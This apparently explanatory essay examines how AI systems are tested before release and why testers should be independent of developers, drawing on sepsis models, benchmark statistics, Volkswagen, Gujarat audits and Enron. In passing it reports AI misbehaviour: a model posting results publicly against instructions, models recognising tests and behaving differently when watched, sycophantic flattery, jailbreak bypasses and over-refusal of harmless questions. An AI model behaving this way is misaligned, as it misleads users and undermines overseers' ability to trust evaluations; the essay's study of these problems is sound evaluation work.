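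The number of people harmed before a repair is roughly the number exposed each day, times the chance that any one of them is harmed that day, times the number of days until the repair. Suppose ten million people use a system daily and it seriously harms one in a million of them each day. It will have harmed 30 people if the developer repairs it in three days, and about 11,000 if the repair takes three years.

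The delay depends largely on whether users can see the fault. People noticed the flattery at once and posted examples, but a nurse who receives no sepsis alert has no reason to suspect that one was missed. The first sepsis model came out in 2018, and the Michigan findings appeared in 2021. Even then, the fix spread slowly, and in August 2025, three years after Epic had released a better version, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one. Similarly, 108 of the 182 device recalls were still unresolved when Lee and colleagues finished their study, 20 of them after more than three years.

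The premise is therefore strongest for harms that are severe, permanent or hard to notice, and for systems with many users. It gives little reason to delay the release of a system whose faults are minor, such as a chatbot that writes bad poems.

### The case for learning from use

OpenAI has long defended a different approach, called iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a series of gradually more capable systems and learns from each how to make the next one safe. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of how powerful AI will arrive. If it arrives in one sudden jump, the best anyone can do is practise by treating today's weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2. If it arrives in steps, experience with the current system is the best evidence about the next. OpenAI now holds the second view, under which "deployment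 aids rather than opposes safety".

Hundreds of millions of users will try many things that testers did not think of. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. No engineer had planned this change, and someone writing tests in 2024 could easily have given it little attention.

OpenAI gives a more recent example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had let some staff use a model built to work alone for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught. In one case it posted results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It found that improving the model's results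 on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real work. On this account, good tests come partly from deployment, so a law against any use before complete testing would require tests that developers do not yet know how to write.

Releasing AI systems in small steps also lets schools, courts and security teams learn from experience how to cope with the technology. If developers held everything back for five years and then released the result, the public would face a very powerful technology with no experience of its weaker versions.

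The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Testing a car in 1900 could have revealed bad brakes, but no test would have predicted suburbs and traffic jams. Testing before release happens when people know least about a system's effects on the world.

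Lawmakers face the same problem, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*. If governments act too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious risks. The researchers favour laws like California's partly because the disclosures such laws require will give later lawmakers more evidence.

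The second side of Collingridge's dilemma, though, counts against relying on use alone. A developer that waits for users to reveal faults will learn about them when they are hardest to fix, as the hospitals still running the old sepsis model illustrate. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that remain easy to correct. Iterative deployment follows that advice when a developer can and will withdraw a system quickly, but not when it has published the weights or thousands of businesses have built on the system.

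### What needs real users

Testers can find some faults without exposing the public to them, by asking a system questions written in advance. These faults include the sepsis model's missed cases, GPT-4o's flattery, bad advice about well-known combinations of painkillers, and GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty. In July OpenAI had stressed how easily tests miss misconduct by models that work alone for long periods, but by September its tests were catching related faults before any customer encountered them.

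Other harms depend on how people use a system and how it affects them. Developers can't learn from a week of testing whether someone will come to rely on a chatbot over a year, or whether nurses will start to ignore an alarm. Testing also tends to miss very rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, 2,000 test questions have only about a 2% chance of finding it, but it would occur about 100 times a day in a service with ten million daily conversations.

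Developers can also learn a good deal from real life without putting anyone at risk. When the four health systems switched to Epic's second model, they kept the first one running silently, scoring real patients without triggering alerts. A hospital could run a new model this way for a few months to learn how it performs on the hospital's own patients before letting it alert anyone. This matters because hospitals differ. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second model, Michigan would have to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Similarly, a chatbot's developer can run a new version on past conversations, if it has the right to use them, and compare the answers. Silent running doesn't show how people respond to a system, but it reveals much of what the first users would otherwise discover.

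The remaining discoveries can only be made with users, but the number of users at the start matters. OpenAI describes a long-running model that was in limited use by its own staff, with monitoring and a way to pause it. The GPT-4o update went from a small A/B test to everyone within two days. Both count as iterative deployment, but only the first exposed few people while OpenAI was still learning. If the reason to increase capability in small steps is to limit the harm from surprises, the same reason supports adding users in small steps.

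OpenAI doesn't treat testing and deployment as alternatives either. It wrote in July that evaluations before deployment "remain essential". In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, it asks governments to strengthen public institutions so they can carry out these evaluations. It goes further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers of the most advanced models should have to document the models' safety before continuing certain training runs, well before any release. The current disagreement is about how much a developer must learn about a system before the first outsider uses it, and how fast the developer may then add more users.

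Testing before release also makes monitoring afterwards more useful. A team that has already removed the common faults can focus on unusual ones, and it can compare new results with earlier ones to notice changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mix for audits: occasional deep reviews, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and automated monitoring in between, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days.

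For the imagined medical chatbot, pharmacists could list the dangerous combinations of painkillers in an afternoon, so the company has no good reason to let patients discover which ones the chatbot gets wrong. After launch, its staff might find that people describe their pills by colour or forget to mention that they have been drinking. The company then adds questions with these problems to the test set, and the next version has to answer them safely before any patient uses it.

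## What a passed test shows and what it can miss

Suppose the next version of the medical chatbot answers 3,000 questions and the doctors find nothing dangerous. The result supports a claim about how often the chatbot could still go wrong, but not the broader claim the company will want to make, that the chatbot is safe.

### The rule of three

Call the chance of a dangerous answer to any one question p. The chance of a safe answer is 1 − p, and if the questions are independent of one another, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find out how large p could be before a clean run would be a real surprise, statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

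(1 − p)^n = 0.05

In natural logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

The limit for 3,000 clean answers is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times would still pass this test about one time in twenty. If it handles ten million conversations a day, it would give 10,000 dangerous answers a day.

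The Canadian statistician James Hanley published this "rule of three" in a 1983 paper on whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 medical article, urged every practising surgeon to learn it. A surgeon who has tried a new operation on 30 patients without a death can be 95% confident only that the death rate is no higher than about 10%.

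The limit is deliberately cautious, but people easily mistake it for a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such a limit in a later decision can backfire. A hospital that took 1 in 1,000 as the true rate might keep a telephone advice line that is actually worse than the system tested. Winkler and his colleagues would rather combine the clean run with whatever else is known. Someone who starts out thinking all failure rates equally likely should expect a rate of about 1 in 3,000 after this test, and someone who knows that the last four versions failed once in 50,000 times should expect a lower one. But outsiders can use that earlier record only if the company shows it to them.

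To lower the limit to one in a million, or ten dangerous answers a day, the company would need three million clean answers. At two minutes each, grading them would take one doctor about 50 years.

### Trials that count for less

The rule works only if the trials are independent and the questions resemble what people will ask. Suppose the 3,000 trials were 30 questions asked 100 times each. If the chatbot gets each question either always right or always wrong, the repeats add no information, and the limit is 3/30, or 10%.

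Real models fall somewhere between that extreme and full independence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, with six tries per question. About half of the models' shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group of four closely related spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same one. The models failed that puzzle on 78 of 108 tries, and the other three a total of 11 times. A hospital that had one chatbot check another's advice would therefore get less protection than their separate failure rates suggest.

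The same benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is also an example of unrepresentative trials. It includes only questions that at least one model in a panel got wrong, so its failure rates are probably higher than those in everyday use. The chatbot's test is more likely to understate failures, because its 3,000 questions in tidy English are easier than what a feverish person types at night.

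Someone trying to misuse a system chooses questions deliberately, not at random. AISI studied more than 30 advanced systems for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, every system tested remained open to some kind of bypass. The time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. That is progress, but a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means little when an attacker can keep trying and share whatever works. For deliberate misuse, reporting how many hours skilled people spent on the attack and how far they got is more informative.

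### Right once and right every time

Most published scores are for a single try at each question. To test how dependable the models were, Kelly and colleagues arranged their questions in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that changed the names, the order or the layout. On their strictest measure, a model answers each question four times and passes a family only if all 16 answers are correct.

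The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Differences between models were also larger on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict measure, partly because it refused some harmless questions.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have gotten 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. This is good for the developer, since a few bad questions are easier to find and fix than errors scattered everywhere.

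The strict measure doesn't show that the models are worse than people at these tasks. Individual people, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they could get 16 right in a row. The single-try rate matters most to a patient who asks one question. Consistency matters more to a hospital whose software queries the model hundreds of times a day without anyone reading the answers, and to a tester who needs to know whether a model that answers correctly today will do so again tomorrow.

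About 73% of the wrong answers were misreadings of images, such as miscounted objects. The 3,000 questions used to test the chatbot were all text. If patients can send it a photograph of a half-used strip of tablets and ask how many they have taken, the company has not tested its ability to read images, which is where it is most likely to fail.

Kelly and colleagues used another model to grade the answers, as anyone with thousands of answers is likely to do. A second model then checked the answers marked wrong and rated about 3% of them correct or defensible. That check can't catch wrong answers marked right, which are the mistakes that would let a dangerous chatbot pass.

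### When the test measures something else

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. A written driving exam is a much more valid test of knowing the rules than of driving. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

The best experiment on this problem comes from biology. By mid-2025, leading models were beating experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and many people took this as a sign that the models could help amateurs make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested that inference in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them all access to the internet. About half, chosen at random, could also use the best models from three companies, without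 the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that modelled virus production, using a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that test questions written by experts in technical language don't show how well a model will help a beginner, who may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Written instructions may also be a poor way to teach manual work.

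The trial is decent evidence against a huge effect from those models, but it does little to rule out a moderate one. So few people finished that the trial was far too small. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the actual rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

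The result also goes out of date quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The trial doesn't contradict that judgment, because its participants used models more than a year older.

### When testers do not find what a system can do

An AI system passes a test for a dangerous ability by doing badly on it. It may do badly because it lacks the ability or because the tester failed to bring it out. Researchers call the effort to bring out an ability "elicitation."

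The participants in the biology trial were probably not very good at using the AI models. Despite four hours of training, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, and some hardly used the models at all. Those who used them most did no better at growing cells, so more use alone did not help, though more skilful use might have. Clumsy use belongs in an estimate of what an untrained person could have done in 2025, but it is a serious flaw in an estimate of what the same models could do for someone who has practised for a year.

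Many models can spend more or less effort reasoning before they answer, and this setting also affects test results. On the strict measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% at its lowest effort and 44.7% at high effort. Testing for a dangerous ability at low effort could therefore badly underestimate the model. Testing reliability at high effort could overestimate it if customers get the low-effort setting.

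Outside testers often have little time and restricted access, which makes them more likely to miss something a system can do. AISI's team took several hours to break one safeguard, so a one-hour test would have found no problem with it.

### When the system notices the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a pass is useful only if the model behaves the same way after the test.

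Recognition of tests is now common. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic reported a lower figure for the same model, 43%, because it counted only conversations in which the awareness affected a choice. As cheema explains, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each conversation, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, with scores of 6 or higher counted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the possibility that awareness is more widespread than the company believes.

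The problem extends across companies and countries. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

It is harder to establish how awareness changes behaviour. The worry is that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told at the start that the test measured its behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the findings very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and the figures come from one artificial task.

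OpenAI researchers found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), all six models studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

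These findings may be more compatible than they seem. The line that peralice added mentioned behaviour as well as a test, so it gave Fable 5.2 a hint about the test's purpose. If beliefs about the purpose matter most, awareness of being tested could make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and subtracting a standard amount would not correct its score. Sometimes it is sensible to discard the result. Anthropic left the full results of three staged scenarios out of the card for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the explanation quoted by Willison (2025), the model had remarked so often that it was being tested that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real emergency.

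### The Volkswagen comparison

Regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

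The laboratory tests were precise and repeatable, which made them easy to recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. The American agency then told carmakers that it would add test conditions they couldn't predict, and from September 2017 the European Union required new types of car to pass a test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory.

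AI testers can copy both changes by varying their tests and comparing the results with behaviour in actual use, which OpenAI has started to track. Replaying past conversations, with permission, is roughly equivalent to the road test.

The comparison with Volkswagen is inexact in several ways, though. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors for the people responsible. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it, and there is no separate piece of code to remove. Volkswagen's software also always made the cars look cleaner, whereas Hsu and Arnesen's models looked worse under test. Finally, testing a car on the open road means measuring one gas and puts nobody at unusual risk, but a chatbot can go wrong in thousands of ways, and testing it in real use could put patients at risk.

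### Pass marks

However accurate a test is, someone has to decide what result counts as a pass. For catastrophic risks, the developers of the most advanced models largely set their own thresholds, and they sometimes change them. For example, Anthropic's August risk report includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but the revision is more convincing if the company makes it before it has the test result.

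A threshold stated in words can leave unclear which results would cross it. The biology evidence for Mythos 5.2, as Mowshowitz quotes it, includes an estimate that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams had produced with it. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Outsiders can't tell whether 30 days or a feasibility score of 5 would have crossed the threshold.

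A pass mark can be absolute, meaning a fixed limit such as one dangerous answer in 10,000, or comparative, meaning the system must be no worse than an alternative, often one people already have. The biology trial was comparative because it measured what AI added beyond internet access. The company might compare the chatbot's advice with a web search or a nurse on the telephone.

The argument for comparing a system with its alternatives is that patients still need advice about their headaches while a company tests its product. If the alternative is a search engine that misleads one person in 100, blocking a chatbot that misleads one in 500 would do harm. But the baseline changes as new systems are released. If each version's failure rate may be 10% higher than the last, the rate can nearly double in seven versions even though every version passes. With dangerous abilities, one careless release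 can lower the standard for everyone, because the next company can point out that its model adds nothing to what is already available. Comparing against a fixed baseline, such as the nurse or the internet without AI, avoids much of this problem. It also helps to require positive evidence that the system is no worse, since a small trial that finds no difference may have missed one.

A strict pass mark will also fail some good systems. Suppose the law wants dangerous answers below 1 in 1,000. One possible rule is to ask 3,000 questions and allow no failures. Another is to ask 7,800 and allow up to three. This is how often a chatbot would pass each test:

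| True rate of dangerous answers | 3,000 questions, no failures allowed | 7,800 questions, up to three allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 99% |

The two tests are equally likely to fail a chatbot right at the limit. But the shorter one wrongly fails a chatbot ten times safer than the law requires about a quarter of the time, while the longer one almost never does. A regulator that wants few false passes without failing safe products has to pay for more questions or require someone else to pay for them. When it can't have both, accepting more false alarms is justified if the potential harm is severe and permanent, but not if it is minor.

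Some results should count as neither a pass nor a fail. Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1, without its trained refusals, could carry out a manipulation campaign, and the score fell within the range for one of the company's thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to separate strong models and its targets were simulated people. That seems reasonable, but an inconclusive result should not count as clearance and should lead to a better test.

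A chatbot can also pass a test for dangerous advice by refusing to give any advice at all. The test therefore needs ordinary questions too, with a separate limit on how many the chatbot may refuse to answer.

### What the report has to state

A reader can't judge a pass without knowing what the company tested, how hard it looked for failures and what it counted as a failure. For the medical chatbot, a useful report would give the exact version tested, including the instructions, filters and effort setting that patients will get. It would give the number of different questions, where they came from and how many times the chatbot answered each one. It would also name the kind of grader, estimate how many dangerous answers the grader misses, and include the upper limit beside the number of failures.

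The report also needs to state the pass mark, when and why the company set it, and the result of every earlier attempt. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-question test. But if it takes the test 14 times, with new questions each time, it has a better than even chance of passing at least once. If the company reported only the last attempt, the report would be accurate but nearly worthless as evidence that the chatbot is safe.

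For tests of misuse, the report should give the testers' skills, the hours they spent and the access they had. For tests of behaviour, it should state how often the system appeared to recognise that it was being tested and whether that changed what it did, or say that this is unknown. It should also list what the company left out of the tests, such as photographs, children's doses or questions in Spanish.

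## Why the tester should be independent of the developer

The person who writes such a report can leave out thirteen failed attempts, and if she works for the company about to launch the chatbot, she has a reason to. She may sincerely believe that the first thirteen tests were badly designed. Advocates of independent auditing want someone with no stake in the launch to check her work. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but there are many questions about how independent those evaluators are.

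### Money, appointment, career and publication

A tester is independent of a developer if the developer can't reward it for a favourable finding or punish it for an unfavourable one. Suppose the chatbot's maker asks a university laboratory to test the chatbot. The laboratory is financially independent if it gets nothing from the company, or gets the same whatever it finds. Its appointment is independent if someone else chose it and the company can't drop it next year. Its researchers' careers may still depend on the company if they hope to work there. And if the company can edit, delay or veto the report, the public will see only what the company allows, however honest the researchers are.

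A tester can be independent of the developer in some ways but not others. For example, METR was financially independent when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2, because it was unpaid, but it lacked independence over publication. No rule requires Anthropic to invite METR back.

A tester can be independent of the developer without being neutral. A rival company would like to find faults, and a charity whose donors fear AI may find it easier to raise money on alarming results. These interests are at least unlikely to lead a tester to pass a dangerous chatbot, which would expose patients to harm. A government that wants its country's AI companies to win, however, might pass one.

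Competence is separate from independence. The developer's own red-teamers are highly competent but not at all independent. A panel of retired judges would be independent but wouldn't know where to look for a chatbot's faults, and if they found none, their report would look much like a clean report from experts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential risks, or protect AI companies more than it protects people.

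### The argument, and the pressure to hurry

The argument for independence has three premises:

1. Developers gain from releasing early and from reporting good results.
2. These interests bias what developers test and what they report.
3. Outsiders without these interests report more truthfully.

If all three premises are true, the public has better reason to rely on outsiders who lack the developer's interests than on the developer. The third premise covers only those outsiders, and a tester that the developer hires may well share the developer's interests.

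Few people in the industry would dispute that competition puts pressure on safety. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), insiders say that the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests with fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

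These accounts were anonymous, and some came from people whose own work OpenAI had rushed. Days are also a crude measure, since software can now run overnight what took a team weeks in 2023. But testing periods have stayed short. SecureBio, for example, had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Developers do sometimes accept a delay. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But a company that waits does so while its competitors launch. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes making every developer wait. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each version of its model with an auditor. It could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and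 possibly rising to 90. This would remove most of the reward for rushing the tests, though a company could still fill the period with easy ones.

### Choosing the best score

The second premise concerns what developers do with their results. Some of the best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. Arena measures popularity rather than safety, but a high rank is valuable to a company.

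Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had been testing many versions of a model on Arena privately and then publishing only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 models. A score depends partly on luck, because each version meets different visitors and different questions, so a company that publishes its highest score will tend to publish a lucky one. In symbols, if S₁ to Sₙ are the scores of n equally good versions, the expected value of the largest is higher than the expected value of any one of them:

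E[max(S₁, …, Sₙ)] > E[S₁]

To test this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other developers in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which operates Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, and that any company may test privately. It also objected to the paper's simulations. These put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another, and the figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as people vote on the released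 model.

LMArena is right that the gap was noise, but a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one. The copies' scores had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes would narrow the margin and bring that excess closer to LMArena's figure of 11. The effect of luck is therefore probably much smaller than 100 points and mostly temporary, but it could still lift a model past several competitors in the week of its launch. LMArena also fairly points out that private tests help companies find versions that really are better, and choosing one of those does not distort the scores.

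Both sides had something to gain. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena has since started selling evaluations, and eight months after that service launched, its revenue was running at $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Asplund's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* describes the business as selling rankings and analytics back to the laboratories it ranks. Arena now has a reason to favour its customers, though this doesn't show that it does.

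The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted in an interview that Llama 4's other published results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Comparisons of developers' own safety or accuracy figures with outside ones are rarer, and their results are more mixed. Outside checks contradicted Epic's figures for its first sepsis model but supported its figures for the second. METR's estimate of the speed-up inside Anthropic did not refute the company's conclusion about its own threshold, but left it open to dispute. Researchers tend to check claims they already doubt, so these few cases can't show how often developers' reports are too favourable.

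### When the client pays the auditor

Who hires the outside tester matters a great deal for the third premise. In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. A small model with invented figures shows the temptation this creates.

An auditor has found a fault. It can report the fault plainly and risk losing the client, or it can shade the report, perhaps by calling the result inconclusive. Let F be the future fees it expects to lose by being plain, p the chance that someone detects the shading, and P the penalty if they do. An auditor that cares only about money will shade the report when

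F > p × P

Suppose the client is worth $2 million in future fees and a plain report has an even chance of driving it away. The expected loss from reporting plainly, F, is then $1 million. If the penalty for shading the report is $10 million and the chance of detection is 5%, the expected penalty is only $500,000, so the tester is better off financially by shading. Honest reporting becomes the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds 10%. At 15%, for example, the expected penalty is $1.5 million.

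A reformer can raise the chance of detection (p) by having someone re-check the auditor's work, or raise the penalty (P) with larger fines. But an auditor with only $3 million can't pay a $10 million fine, so if an honest report would lose that auditor $1 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed one in three. Taking the choice of auditor away from the client reduces the loss from reporting honestly (F). If the auditor loses nothing by it, even a small risk of detection should be enough. The model is too pessimistic about auditors who value honesty for its own sake, and it leaves out those who shade reports without noticing, whom no penalty will deter.

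### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested such reforms with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed an outside audit every year, with measurements in three seasons. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. Among other rules, an audit firm could not work for the same factory more than three years running, and the regulator could strike it off for false reports. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, when a proper one would typically have cost around 40,000 rupees, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

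The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

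Late in the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at some of those remaining factories, without warning the factories' auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just inside the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

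The new system made such false readings about 80% less likely. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result, because auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them than at the ones that had hired them.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. (J-PAL is a research network that runs randomised trials of policies.) The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator mostly reserved closure and disconnection from the power supply for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group,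 and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers thought those readings were genuine because the factories had long records of violations.

The evidence on honesty is therefore stronger than the evidence on pollution. It also supports the reforms only as a package, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, so that neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits whom.

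### Enron

Even prestigious American accountants faced the same temptation. Enron, a Texas energy company, used partnerships to hide debts and losses, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit. In February 2001 its partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year. A month later, after complaints from Enron, Andersen removed from its Enron work a partner who had objected to some of the company's accounting.

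Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose them. But the career of the partner in charge of the audit depended on Enron. A large audit firm may therefore be less independent than its accounts suggest. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, the firm had all but disappeared. In the terms of the model, the penalty P was far larger than F, but the people involved presumably thought p was tiny or didn't think they were doing anything wrong.

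Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to their audit clients. The act also moved the choice of auditor from the client's managers to a committee of its directors, but the client still pays the auditor.

### Few auditors and few clients

The Gujarat reforms would be harder to apply to frontier AI. The experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year and hundreds of factories. Only a few companies train frontier models, and only a few outside groups can test them thoroughly. If an official draws one of three names at random, the developer has a good idea who is coming and a reason to stay on friendly terms with all three. An auditor with four clients of similar size loses a quarter of its income when one leaves.

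Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where such learning is costly, an auditor should stay longer than a year before rotating. That makes sense for AI, though people who work together for three years may become reluctant to embarrass each other.

One advantage of a small market is that a well-known auditor has a reputation to protect. But credit ratings, a field with a few dominant agencies, suggest that reputation isn't enough. In one study that Duflo and colleagues cite, researchers compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

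Central payment is easier to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund, and someone else could choose the auditor and set the fee. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the client pay the auditor. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Cooling-off periods could leave this small field short of testers, because many of the people best able to test a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one.

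Re-checking works well for some AI tests and badly for others. In Gujarat, the engineers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same chimneys and outlets and by the same methods. A second team of doctors can re-grade a medical chatbot's answers in the same way. But Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about this that an outsider could cleanly verify. Two honest testers might disagree, so a different result on re-checking would not reliably show that the first report was slanted.

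### Running a test and vouching for it

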